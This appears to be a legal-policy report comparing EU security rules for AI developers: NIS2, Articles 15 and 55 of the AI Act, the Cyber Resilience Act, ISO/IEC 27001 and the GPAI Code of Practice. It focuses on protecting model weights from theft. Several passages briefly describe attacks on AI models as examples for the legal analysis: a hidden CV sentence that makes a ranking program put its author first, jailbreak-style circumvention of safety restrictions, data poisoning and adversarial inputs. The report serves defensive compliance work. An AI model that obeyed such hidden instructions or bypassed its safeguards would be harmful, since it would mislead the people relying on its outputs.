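|---|---|
| (a) Policies on risk analysis and system security | Include theft of the weights among the risks assessed |
| (b) Incident handling | Detect and stop unusual copying of very large files |
| (c) Business continuity, backups and crisis management | Protect backup copies as well as the originals |
| (d) Supply chain security | Examine the security of the cloud company that hosts training |
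| (e) Secure purchase, development and maintenance of systems, including handling of vulnerabilities | Fix flaws quickly in the software that runs the model |
| (f) Procedures for assessing whether the measures work | Hire testers to try to reach the weights |
| (g) Basic cyber hygiene and training | Install updates promptly and train researchers to spot phishing |
| (h) Cryptography and, where appropriate, encryption | Encrypt the weights in storage |
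| (i) Staff security, access control and asset management | Record every copy of the weights and who can read it |
| (j) Multi-factor or continuous authentication and secure communications, where appropriate | Require a second proof of identity for administrator accounts |

A company may take costs into account, but when judging what is proportionate it must also consider the severity of possible incidents, "including their societal and economic impact". This is an important difference from ISO/IEC 27001. The manager in the earlier example, who counted only the company's own losses, would struggle to defend that calculation under NIS2. But like Article 55 of the AI Act, NIS2 does not specify which attackers a company must be able to stop, so two authorities could reasonably disagree about whether a lab has to withstand a foreign intelligence service.

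Article 20 requires the company's management body, usually its board, to approve the security measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Its members must also take training. National law must make it possible to hold them liable if the company breaches Article 21, but under recital 128, member states do not have to make individuals liable for damage to third parties. As a last resort, authorities can also seek to temporarily ban the chief executive of an essential entity from exercising managerial functions. Under ISO/IEC 27001, by contrast, a manager well below board level can accept a risk.

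### More detail for digital companies

NIS2 describes each of its ten security measures in a short phrase, which leaves a lot to interpretation. The Commission therefore adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 in October 2024 for certain digital services, including cloud, data centre and managed services and search engines. The regulation's annex expands the ten measures into detailed requirements under 13 headings. For example, companies must divide their networks into zones, restrict administrator accounts and control physical access to their premises.

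The detailed annex does not cover research organisations. A lab that falls under NIS2 only as a research organisation therefore has to follow the ten measures and any requirements national law adds, while a lab with a search-enabled chatbot also has to follow the annex.

The Commission based the regulation's requirements partly on ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, according to the recitals. In June 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published non-binding guidance with advice on each requirement, examples of evidence, and a mapping to ISO/IEC 27001 and other standards. A company certified to ISO/IEC 27001 should therefore already have many of the documents it needs.

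The ISO standard does not fully match the regulation. Annex A of the standard is only a checklist, whereas a company may depart from one of the regulation's requirements only where the text allows it, for instance with the words "where appropriate", and must record its reasons. Neither the regulation nor the guidance treats a certificate as proof of compliance.

### Could the model security duty replace NIS2?

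Article 4 of NIS2 prevents some duplication. If a sector-specific EU law imposes security or incident-reporting duties that are "at least equivalent in effect", companies follow that law instead of the corresponding parts of NIS2. The standard example is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to banks and other financial companies in place of those parts, according to recital 28.

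Article 55 of the AI Act probably does not have the same effect, though it too demands cybersecurity and comes with its own supervisor. The AI Act applies across the economy, so it is doubtful that it counts as a sector-specific law. Even if model providers were a sector, Article 55 protects only the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer could comply with it without having the plan that NIS2 requires, under measure (c), for restoring customers' service after an attack.

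The Code of Practice contains more detailed measures, but it is voluntary, and Article 4 of NIS2 concerns what a law requires. The AI Act's incident reporting duty does not meet Article 4 either, because Article 4 requires that the national teams handling NIS2 incidents get immediate access to the reports. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities, but those teams are not guaranteed immediate access.

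A developer covered by both laws must therefore comply with both. Complying with NIS2 does not by itself satisfy the AI Act's model security duty. For example, a user who tricks a model into ignoring its safety restrictions might not compromise any data or service in the NIS2 sense, but recital 115 of the AI Act lists circumvention of safety measures among the things a provider should guard against.

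### Belgium accepts certificates, Germany does not

The directive itself gives ISO/IEC 27001 certificates no legal effect. Member states must encourage the use of international standards (Article 25) and may require certification under European cybersecurity schemes (Article 24), but ISO/IEC 27001 is not one of those schemes. Each country therefore largely decides what legal effect a certificate has.

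Belgium has gone furthest in the companies' favour. Its NIS2 law, which took effect in October 2024, requires essential entities to undergo regular conformity assessments. They can be certified under ISO/IEC 27001 or the CyberFundamentals framework from the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB), or have the CCB inspect them. A company with either certificate is presumed to meet the security requirements.

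The ISO certificate must have a suitable scope and Statement of Applicability. If NIS2 covers a training cluster, a certificate for the API platform alone, as in the earlier example, should not be enough.

Germany's law, in force since 6 December 2025, contains no general presumption of this kind, so a certificate that can shift the burden of proof in Belgium may serve only as supporting evidence in Germany. It can still help a company document its measures, but the authority may ask whether those measures cover everything the law requires.

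AI developers cannot simply choose to be supervised by the more convenient country. A US lab whose main establishment is in Ireland is supervised by the Irish authority for its cloud and search services, however many Belgian customers it has. Belgium's presumption also applies only to NIS2, so the AI Office does not have to accept it as evidence that model weights are adequately protected.

### What organisations found when they prepared

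No published case study of NIS2 compliance appears to concern an AI developer, but studies of other organisations give some idea of the work involved. Galvão and colleagues helped Celbi, a Portuguese pulp mill that employs one of them, prepare for NIS2 before Portugal had passed its law implementing the directive. They searched the directive for passages about companies, then read it in full to catch anything the search had missed. They compared the resulting 29 recitals and 18 references to articles with Celbi's existing practices and identified ten areas for further work.

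Only one of the ten, secure software development, received high priority. Celbi is a pulp mill, but its group has teams that write applications for internal use and for joint projects with suppliers. The project produced 13 guidance documents on subjects such as suppliers and incident reporting. Nobody measured Celbi's security before and after, so we don't know whether the documents improved it.

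The paper also cites a study by de Wit of two Belgian makers of medical supplies, which used the CyberFundamentals self-assessment. Both companies scored higher for carrying out security measures than for documenting them. For such companies, part of the work of complying with NIS2 would be writing down what they already do. But two self-assessments are weak evidence. The Korean experience with certification suggests that the opposite problem, good documents and poor practice, is also common.

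Fischer-Hübner, Martucci and colleagues surveyed 19 organisations in Sweden and interviewed people from six of them for *Cybersecurity Competence for Organisations in Inner Scandinavia* (2025). Five of the six large companies surveyed felt well or somewhat prepared for the new EU rules on managing security risks, and none wanted a course on them. Eight of the 11 smaller companies wanted one. This difference is only suggestive, because the sample is tiny and came from a regional IT network, but it is consistent with the costs that smaller companies reported for ISO certification.

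Most of the organisations interviewed used the ISO 27000 standards to analyse their risks. One, a municipality, followed a government method based on those standards. Its security chief recalled that in a national cybersecurity check it had reached only the lowest level in every area except its schools, which had a better training programme. An interviewee from a large defence company said that certificates and outside audits can measure how secure an organisation is, but that the security of its products is harder to determine.

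## 2024: The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act are linked for AI systems but not for models

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and the CRA in October 2024, and the two laws overlap. A program that ranks job applicants on a recruiter's laptop is both a high-risk AI system and a product with digital elements, so its maker has to secure it under both laws. Legislators wrote a link into the CRA so that such companies don't have to prove the same thing twice. The AI Act contains a similar link for EU cybersecurity certificates. Both links cover only high-risk AI systems, so a company that has to secure a systemic-risk model under Article 55 of the AI Act cannot use either.

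### What the CRA link requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 12 of the CRA, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity part on three conditions:

- The product meets the requirements in Part I of the CRA's Annex I. For example, it has no known exploitable vulnerabilities at release, and it protects the confidentiality of the data it handles.
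- The manufacturer's processes meet Part II of the annex, which covers finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities.
- The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer formally takes responsibility for the product's compliance, demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

Because of the condition on the declaration, a manufacturer that had checked the recruitment program only for ordinary flaws, such as weak password storage, could not rely on the link. Under recital 51, the risk assessment should also cover attempts by outsiders to change how the AI behaves, such as data poisoning (planting misleading examples in the training data) and adversarial attacks (using inputs designed to make a model go wrong). The manufacturer must still prove accuracy and robustness separately.

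The AI Act's own assessment procedure normally applies to both sets of requirements, so the maker of the recruitment program assesses it without an outside body. An exception covers some products that the CRA classes as "important" or "critical". One example is network management software with an AI component that helps keep critical digital infrastructure running safely. The maker could assess it alone under the AI Act, but network management systems are important products under the CRA, and an outside body must examine them unless the maker has fully applied suitable standards. Where the CRA requires an outside examination, Article 12 keeps that requirement for the software's cybersecurity, and the maker assesses the rest itself under the AI Act.

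Only products that fall under the CRA can benefit from this link. The CRA excludes medical devices and motor vehicles, which other EU laws cover. A recruitment tool that customers use only through a web browser is generally not a CRA product either, so its maker must prove compliance with Article 15 in some other way. Because companies often sell such tools as online services, the link probably leaves out a large share of high-risk AI systems. Nobody has needed it yet, because the main requirements for high-risk systems and for CRA products do not apply until December 2027.

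### EU cybersecurity certificates

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system is also presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate, or a manufacturer's statement of conformity, under a scheme based on the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The Commission must have published the scheme's reference in the Official Journal, and the presumption applies only as far as the certificate or statement covers those requirements. One existing scheme, the EUCC, builds on the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of IT products. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not qualify because it isn't issued under an EU scheme.

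*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that cybersecurity in the Cybersecurity Act includes protection against accidents, whereas Article 15 of the AI Act places accidents under robustness and uses cybersecurity for deliberate attacks. A certificate under the Cybersecurity Act could therefore contain evidence of how a system copes with a failed component without giving its holder a presumption of conformity with the AI Act's robustness requirement.

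### Why the links stop short of models

Both clauses refer to high-risk AI systems and to the requirements of Article 15. The model security duty is in another chapter and applies to models rather than systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that builds an AI agent on another company's general-purpose model creates a separate regulated object. That company is responsible for the resulting system, while responsibility for the model stays with the model's provider.

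The same rules apply when one company makes both the system and the model. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose model embedded in a high-risk system must meet both sets of requirements. If a developer builds the recruitment program around its own systemic-risk model and signs a valid CRA declaration, the program counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but the developer must still show that it protects the model's weights under Article 55. Graux and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about NIS2 in their European Parliament study.

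The wording of the AI Act makes it difficult for a provider to argue that legislators forgot about models and that a court should fill the gap. Article 40, which gives harmonised standards legal effect, names both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but Article 42(2) names only high-risk systems. Legislators also could have added models in July 2026, when they copied the CRA link into the AI Act, but did not.

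### How Articles 15 and 55 differ

| | Article 15 | Article 55(1)(d), read with recital 115 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must protect | High-risk AI systems | Systemic-risk models and their physical infrastructure |
| Required level | "Appropriate" | "Adequate" |
| Deliberate harm | Attempts by outsiders to alter a system's use, outputs or performance; listed AI attacks, including attacks on confidentiality | Cyberattacks, theft, unauthorised access and release, circumvention of safety measures |
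| Accidents | A separate robustness duty covers errors and faults | Accidental leakage of the model |
| Measures named | Technical solutions | Technical solutions, operational measures, policies, digital and physical access controls |

Nolte and colleagues present arguments for and against reading "adequate" security for models as a lower standard than "appropriate" security for AI systems, but the stronger case is that both words require the same level. In everyday English, "adequate" suggests good enough, while "appropriate" suggests right for the situation. They suggest a lower level for models might make sense because a general-purpose model has so many uses that its particular risks are hard to identify. However, recital 115 uses both words about the same measures, and the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions of the Act use a single word in both articles. All language versions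 of an EU law have equal authority. It would also be odd to demand less security for the models that legislators singled out as a danger to society at large.

The treatment of theft matters more for model weights. Copying the weights of a recruitment program doesn't change its outputs or performance. Article 15 does list confidentiality attacks among the threats that providers must address, and Nolte and colleagues count theft of model weights among the dangers it covers. But that list concerns "AI-specific" vulnerabilities. The researchers propose identifying these by asking whether the weakness would disappear if the maker replaced the AI model with a program that follows fixed, hand-written rules.

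A hidden sentence in a CV that makes a program rank its author first exploits an AI-specific weakness, because a fixed points system would ignore the sentence. An unlocked storage folder is an ordinary weakness, because it would expose a spreadsheet just as easily as a file of model weights. A thief is likely to look for this sort of weakness. Article 15 covers ordinary vulnerabilities too, but in the context of keeping outsiders from altering the system. A company could therefore defend well against the attacks that Article 15 emphasises and still have its weights stolen.

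Article 15 mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether providers must also take organisational measures, such as vetting staff. Recital 115 is clearer for models because it includes operational measures and policies.

Article 55 requires less in one respect. Nolte and colleagues found that it does not require models to be robust against accidental problems, such as noisy data or users whose questions differ from the training examples. They suggest that complex political negotiations may explain the omission, since the Commission's first draft of the Act did not cover general-purpose models. They wrote their legal analysis before anyone had much experience with either article, so a court could still read both differently.

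### The ways to prove compliance under Article 55

One option for model providers under Article 55(2) is to meet a harmonised standard that covers the model security duty, which would give them a presumption of conformity. No such standard exists. The draft European cybersecurity standard for AI, prEN 18282, supports Article 15, so even a finished version would not create a presumption for models.

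Until a harmonised standard is published, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The Act does not use the word "presumption" for codes, and signing one is little proof of compliance, because the AI Office can check whether the signatory follows the code.

A provider that uses neither a standard nor an approved code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Article 55 sets no criteria for this assessment. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such a provider could compare its measures with those in an approved code and explain the gaps, so the code influences even companies that refuse to sign it.

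### What ISO/IEC 27001 can contribute

CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's standards bodies, have adopted ISO/IEC 27001 as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 27001. The Commission has not cited it in support of Article 55, so it is not a harmonised standard for that article, and "EN" on a certificate makes no legal difference here.

The Commission could reasonably cite the existing standard for management tasks, such as assigning responsibilities and reviewing access rights. But citing it would not solve much, because it sets no specific level of protection for providers to meet, which leaves open what counts as adequate.

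The certificate is more useful as part of a case for alternative adequate means. Suppose the AI Office asks a provider outside the Code how it protects its newest model, and the provider sends its Statement of Applicability and a certificate that covers the training cluster and every place it stores weights. This would help with much of recital 115, because the Annex A controls address digital and physical access, security policies and data leak prevention, and an auditor has sampled them.

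The AI Office would still not know which attackers the provider can keep out. The provider could add results from a penetration test in which skilled testers tried to copy the weights. It would also need separate evidence on users who bypass the model's safety restrictions through prompts, because an ISO/IEC 27001 audit need not examine a model's answers. And it should redo any risk calculation that counted only its own losses. With these additions, the certificate saves some work, mainly because the AI Office does not have to examine routine controls one by one.

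### Is a model a product with digital elements?

The products discussed so far have been complete AI systems. If a model were itself a product under the CRA, its developer would have to meet the CRA's security requirements for the model, whether or not doing so counted towards compliance with the AI Act.

The CRA defines a product with digital elements as any hardware or software, together with its remote processing. The regulation applies only if a company supplies the product on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges money, and the product's expected use includes a connection to a device or network. The connection can be indirect, since recital 9 includes links through files and programming interfaces. Almost any usable model would meet this connection requirement.

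The European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA*, first published on 3 December 2025, address stand-alone software. The Commission then published more detailed guidance as a draft in March 2026 and approved the final text on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes this guidance as adopted, but according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, formal adoption is expected only once all language versions are ready. The guidance is not binding in either case, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the CRA means.

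The March draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) left the CRA's relationship with the AI Act to possible later guidance. The CRA's general definitions therefore determine whether a model is a product, and the answer depends on how the developer supplies it.

### Weights offered for download

The CRA defines software as the part of an information system "which consists of computer code". The European Commission explains in the March draft that this can generally mean machine code, the instructions a processor carries out, or source code, the instructions a programmer writes. Model weights are numbers that a separate program reads and multiplies with a user's input, so they are neither machine code nor source code. On this reading, a bare file of weights is data, and publishing it does not place software on the market.

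A court would have to stretch the CRA's text to include bare weights, because the definition depends on what software consists of, not on what it achieves. The argument for including them is that weights do the job of code. In older translation programs, for instance, programmers wrote the translation rules, while in newer ones the weights determine the result. It would be strange if a developer could escape a product security law by replacing its instructions with numbers.

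Developers rarely publish only a model's weights. A download often includes a program for running the model, and some file formats can carry code that runs when a user opens the file. If a developer supplies the weights and a program together for customers to run, the package looks much more like a software product. The weights would then be part of that product, because the program is useless without them.

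Even a package of this kind may fall outside the CRA if it is free and open-source software. To qualify, the developer must openly share the source code under a licence that lets everyone use, modify and redistribute it. Many "open" models would not qualify because their licences forbid certain uses or restrict large competitors. A model with such a licence could fall under the CRA even if the download is free.

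Truly open-source software falls under the CRA only if its maker monetises it. The maker can do this by charging a price, selling technical support at a profit, requiring personal data for purposes such as advertising, or offering a platform through which it sells other services. The rule is harder to apply in the common case where a developer gives a model away and also sells access to the same model on its own servers. An authority might see the free version as advertising for the paid one. The developer could answer that people who download the model never need the developer's servers. If the free version works fully on its own, the developer seems to have the better argument, but the outcome would depend on the details.

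A company that supports an open-source model's development over a long period without monetising the model may count as an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties. A website that only hosts other people's models is normally neither a manufacturer nor a distributor.

Applying the full CRA to a downloadable model would also raise practical problems. Manufacturers must not release a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If every prompt that gets a model past its restrictions counts as such a vulnerability, few language models could be sold, because complex models cannot resist every attack, as Nolte and colleagues note. Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. For a model with 100 billion weights, one security update could require users to download another 200 gigabytes.

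The CRA would protect the people who run the model from flaws in the model. It would not keep the weights secret, because the developer has already published them.

### A model inside an app

An app that a user installs on a phone or computer is a product with digital elements, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary of the final guidance. If the app's model runs on the device, the model is part of what the manufacturer supplies, whether one calls the weights code or data. A manufacturer that uses another company's model must check that the model doesn't compromise the app's security. If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must fix the vulnerability in its own product and tell the component's maker.

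The model security duty will rarely apply to models small enough to run on a phone. By the same rule of thumb, a model with 3 billion weights would have to train on about 560 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, 33 times as many as the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example. The Commission could still designate a small model that proved exceptionally capable.

The most capable models run on servers, and phone apps send them questions. The CRA covers such servers as a *remote data processing solution* if the processing happens at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed the software or had it developed under its responsibility. The servers behind a developer's own chatbot app meet all three conditions. Recital 11 includes almost the same example, a mobile app that needs an interface provided by its manufacturer's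 own service.

A second company might pay for access to the same model and build a different chatbot app on it. That company did not develop the model or the server software, so the servers would normally fall outside its product. The same server, with the same weights, can therefore be part of one company's product and not of another's.

When the servers fall within the CRA, the requirement to protect the confidentiality of data could extend to the weights stored on them, because Annex I covers more than personal data. This is the closest the CRA comes to protecting a systemic-risk model from theft. But under recital 11, a manufacturer need not secure its whole network to comply with these rules, so the training cluster, with its original weights and earlier versions, would usually remain outside them.

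### A model behind an API

Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the final guidance, software that runs remotely and that users only access is not a product with digital elements. A web application is outside the CRA unless it supports the functions of another product. The European Commission's March draft was less clear because it referred to making software available for "download or remote access". Under the final version, the CRA does not cover a model that customers reach only through an API, though NIS2 may cover it as a cloud service.

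However, developers often provide more than pure API access, such as a small software library that sends requests to the model or a coding assistant that runs on the customer's computer. These programs run on the user's side and can do very little without the remote model, so if the developer supplies them commercially, the servers behind them may count as remote data processing. A free, open-source library might avoid this, but an authority could see it as a way to sell API access. A developer that wants to stay outside the CRA would have to check every program it distributes, including browser extensions.

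The servers could then fall under the CRA as part of a product, under NIS2 as part of a cloud service, and under Article 55 of the AI Act as the place where a systemic-risk model runs. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the guidance for leaving the overlap between the CRA and NIS2 unresolved for remote processing. The Center is an industry coalition with an interest in fewer rules, but the problem is real for API developers, who may have to document the same access controls under both laws.

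### A model used only in-house

The CRA does not apply to a model that a company trains for its own staff and supplies to nobody else, because the company does not make it available on the market. Nor does the CRA prevent the company from using such a model for years, without releasing it, to write code for products it sells. Those products must meet the CRA's requirements, but the model does not become part of them.

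The AI Act is less clear about models used internally. Recital 97 suggests that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties, even in some cases of internal use. But it excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A developer that keeps its most capable model for internal research might rely on this exclusion, even though a thief could do as much damage with that model as with one on sale.

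### Should the CRA link extend to models?

One argument for extending the link to models is that both laws can apply to the same servers. From December 2027, a developer with a chatbot app will have to assess the security of its servers under the CRA, and the AI Office can ask about those servers under Article 55 of the AI Act. Legislators have already accepted CRA compliance as evidence about AI-specific attacks on high-risk systems, some of which contain general-purpose models. It is hard to see why the same assessment of the same servers should count for high-risk systems but not for models.

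The CRA is also usefully stricter than ISO/IEC 27001. Addleshaw Goddard notes that a manufacturer must judge risks by the level of security the product needs, which may differ from the level of risk the company is willing to accept. A manager could not dismiss a danger to users merely because preventing it would cost the company more than it would save.

However, the CRA's idea of risk centres on the product and its use, while the main danger from stolen weights comes from people who run the model on their own machines, outside the product. The CRA's requirements also apply to products that companies supply, but a thief can take a model during training, months before any product contains it. A developer that sells only API access may have no CRA declaration, so the link would not help some of the companies with the most valuable weights.

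Under the CRA, manufacturers may assess most products themselves, and only those on the lists of important and critical products face stricter procedures, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. An ordinary chatbot app is probably not on those lists. If a CRA declaration counted as compliance with Article 55, a developer could largely meet the security duty for a systemic-risk model by signing its own declaration, and the AI Office would have to accept it.

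These objections rule out a full link. A partial link would be defensible if it were limited to the software and servers that a CRA assessment has covered, and Article 42(2) already contains suitable wording for certificates. But the gain would be modest, because a provider can submit its CRA risk assessment and test results to the AI Office today as part of its alternative adequate means of compliance. The AI Office can then use this evidence for the servers and ask separately about the training cluster.

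## September 2024 to July 2025: The Code of Practice compared with ISO/IEC 27001 and NIS2

The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is the most detailed official account of what "adequate" cybersecurity means under Article 55 of the AI Act. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote it, and signing is voluntary for providers of systemic-risk models. Two of its drafts required signatories to align their general security with ISO/IEC 27001 and NIS2. The final security provisions mention neither, but a company that follows both will already have taken roughly half of the listed measures.

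### Four versions of the security text

Drafting began on 30 September 2024, according to *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The first draft came out on 14 November, when the European Commission announced it in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Each provider would have to describe how it protected its unreleased model weights. The draft listed protections a provider might use, such as access controls and accredited security reviews, but its security measure named no standard. The experts asked participants which standards should apply and how they should differ from security standards in other fields.

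Participants returned 354 survey responses, and some wanted more concrete measures. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues therefore set the level of security at 3 on RAND's five-level scale. They expected comments on whether that was the right level.

The second draft also required general practices, such as password rules and software updates, to be in line with ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, NIS2, the CRA and NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For the measures on stored weights, software interfaces and insiders, the draft cited only technical standards, mostly from NIST, so the experts were already linking ISO/IEC 27001 only to routine security.

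The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). This time the complaint was that the security measures were too prescriptive. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts made level 3 "or equivalent" a binding minimum and turned the individual measures into examples. They kept the named standards but dropped the numerical targets, such as applying the measures to 100% of the copies of signatories' unreleased weights.

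The final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, appeared on 10 July, more than two months after the AI Act's deadline. It dropped the binding RAND level and all the named security standards and laws, but made the individual measures firmer again. A signatory must now take each measure or replace it with something that achieves the same objective.

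| Version | Attackers to plan for | Standards and laws named for security | Individual measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Not specified | None | Options |
| Second draft, December 2024 | RAND level 3; level 4 or above encouraged for providers that expect attacks by states | ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53, 800-115 and 800-171, INCITS 359-2004, NIS2, CRA | Minimum list |
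| Third draft, March 2025 | At least RAND level 3 or equivalent; level 4 for providers that reasonably foresee attackers of that strength | The same | Examples |
| Final, July 2025 | Attackers the provider names, including a fixed minimum | None; RAND's report is an example of guidance for the provider's reporting | Required, unless the provider substitutes an equivalent |

The drafts also covered "associated assets", such as training code, training data and unpublished algorithms, but in the final version the measures on storage and access concern only the weights. Recital 115 of the AI Act mentions algorithms and data sets alongside weights, so a provider that protected only its weights would leave part of the recital unaddressed. An ISO/IEC 27001 system with a suitable scope can cover all of these assets.

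### RAND's levels and the minimum attacker

RAND published its report *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. Each of its security levels describes the strongest kind of attacker that a company can probably stop:

- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- **Level 3:** criminal syndicates and insiders.
- **Level 4:** ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking organisations.
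- **Level 5:** those organisations' highest-priority operations.

The report also estimates the resources each kind of attacker can use. For level 3, these are about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. For level 4, they are about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million and the help of a state.

The final Code no longer requires level 3, but it keeps the description of the attacker almost word for word. Under Measure 6.1, signatories set a "Security Goal" that states which attackers their protections must withstand. It must include "non-state external threats", which Samwald and colleagues define as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. These attackers already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company. The goal must also include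 insiders and any other attackers the company expects.

A signatory must therefore still plan for roughly the level 3 attacker, even though it doesn't have to use RAND's scale. The Financial Times ratings described earlier would put OpenAI and Anthropic close to this minimum, if the unnamed sources were right.

The bigger change concerns state attackers. The third draft had a clear trigger for level 4, while the final version leaves the provider to decide which other attackers it expects. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so even at the low end, a thief who spent €1 million would get something that cost roughly a hundred times as much to make. A foreign intelligence service has good reason to spend more. A provider of one of the most capable models would struggle to justify expecting no such attack, and if its Security Goal leaves states out, the AI Office can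 ask why.

The definition is based on the attackers' capability rather than their number, so two people whose AI tools let them do the work of ten would count. As such tools improve, more groups will reach the minimum, but the minimum will not rise unless the Code is amended.

### Why did the named standards disappear?

The second and third drafts explain what changed in their security measures and why. The final security commitment has no such explanation, so the reason for removing the standards is unclear.

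Pressure to shorten the text probably contributed. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, calls parts of the draft overly complex and asks the experts to merge the security commitment with three others. But none of its recommendations concerns RAND's level 3 or the named standards, so it is weak evidence that companies wanted those removed.

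There were also good legal reasons to remove them. A certified company might have read "accord with ISO/IEC 27001" to mean that its certificate was enough to comply. References to NIS2 and the CRA added little, because those laws bind the companies they cover whether or not a voluntary code mentions them. A named standard can also go out of date, as the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 did. These explanations are plausible, but nobody involved appears to have confirmed them publicly.

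The change matters less for a certified company than it seems. The company can no longer cite a sentence naming its standard, but a certificate alone would never have been enough under the third draft, which required general practices to accord with the standards and also meet level 3.

### What signatories commit to

Under Commitment 6, signatories provide adequate cybersecurity for their models and physical infrastructure throughout the model lifecycle. They aim to keep the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft "acceptable". They can phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable, so an early test version may need less protection than a finished one.

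The commitment ends for a model when the company publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. A company that withdraws a chatbot from sale but keeps the weights on a backup drive must still protect the drive.

The Code's security commitment has a potentially large exemption for any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The rationale is that a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But it is unclear how to compare two models when one is better at programming and the other is better at biology. Article 55 of the AI Act contains no such exemption, so if the model still counts as a systemic-risk model, its provider must ensure adequate security and could not rely on the Code to show that it has done so.

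Under ISO/IEC 27001, by contrast, a company decides through its own risk assessment how much protection its weights need. If a better free model appears, the company may decide that its old weights need less protection, but it can still value them as a trade secret.

### Where a certificate can still help

Recital (d) is the Code's main basis for using outside standards. It recognises that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that these cover the chapter. The words "may be able" do not guarantee this, and signatories can rely on a standard only for what it covers. For example, a provider with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for its training cluster can reasonably cite it for software updates, which the standard covers well, but not for a protection that the standard never mentions.

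The same recital describes the chapter as part of EU law, complemented by other EU laws. A signatory covered by NIS2 must therefore still comply with NIS2, however well it follows the Code.

Measure 7.3 matters more in practice. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report describes the Security Goal, all the security measures and how they meet the goal, including how far they align with relevant international standards or other guidance. The measure gives only RAND's report as an example. A certified company would naturally submit its Statement of Applicability here, which lists the controls it uses and omits. But the AI Office will read the statement as part of an argument about particular attackers, so a list that doesn't explain whom the controls would stop would omit most of what the company needs to show.

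The Code lets a company depart from its listed measures, but on stricter terms than ISO/IEC 27001. A company following the ISO standard may leave out an Annex A control if it records a good reason. Under Measure 6.2 of the Code, it must put another protection in place that achieves the same objective, and Measure 7.3 requires it to justify the substitute in the Model Report. For example, the Code lists keeping encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside a computer. A company could instead keep them in a separate, locked hardware device and explain why that is at least as safe, but it could not leave out the protection just because the chips were too expensive.

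Measure 7.4 also calls for any available reports from independent external security reviews. An ISO audit report may not qualify, because these reviews are meant to validate whether the protections work, while an ISO auditor mostly examines how the company manages security. The reviewer must also be independent, which Samwald and colleagues define as having no financial dependence on the signatory. A large auditor with thousands of clients would probably meet that definition, but a small one that earned a third of its income from a single AI lab might not.

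### Following the Code is not conclusive evidence

Under Objective A, the Code is a guide for demonstrating compliance, but adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, goes further and describes a "presumption of conformity" for companies that follow the Code.

Objective A and the Act support a more cautious reading. Article 55 uses the word "presumption" only for harmonised standards, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* described the Code as a possible bridge until such a standard exists. A signatory could take every listed measure and still fall short, for instance if testers repeatedly copied its weights. Signing does have practical advantages, as CSET says, because the AI Office knows what to look for.

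A certificate used under the Code is therefore indirect evidence, not proof, that a company complies with Article 55. The certificate is evidence that the company has taken some of the Code's measures, and taking those measures is evidence of compliance.

### Appendix 4 compared with ISO/IEC 27002 and the NIS2 regulation

Appendix 4 of the Code lists 25 security objectives, each with at least one measure. The table compares them with the controls in ISO/IEC 27002 and with Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690, the detailed NIS2 rules for certain digital services.

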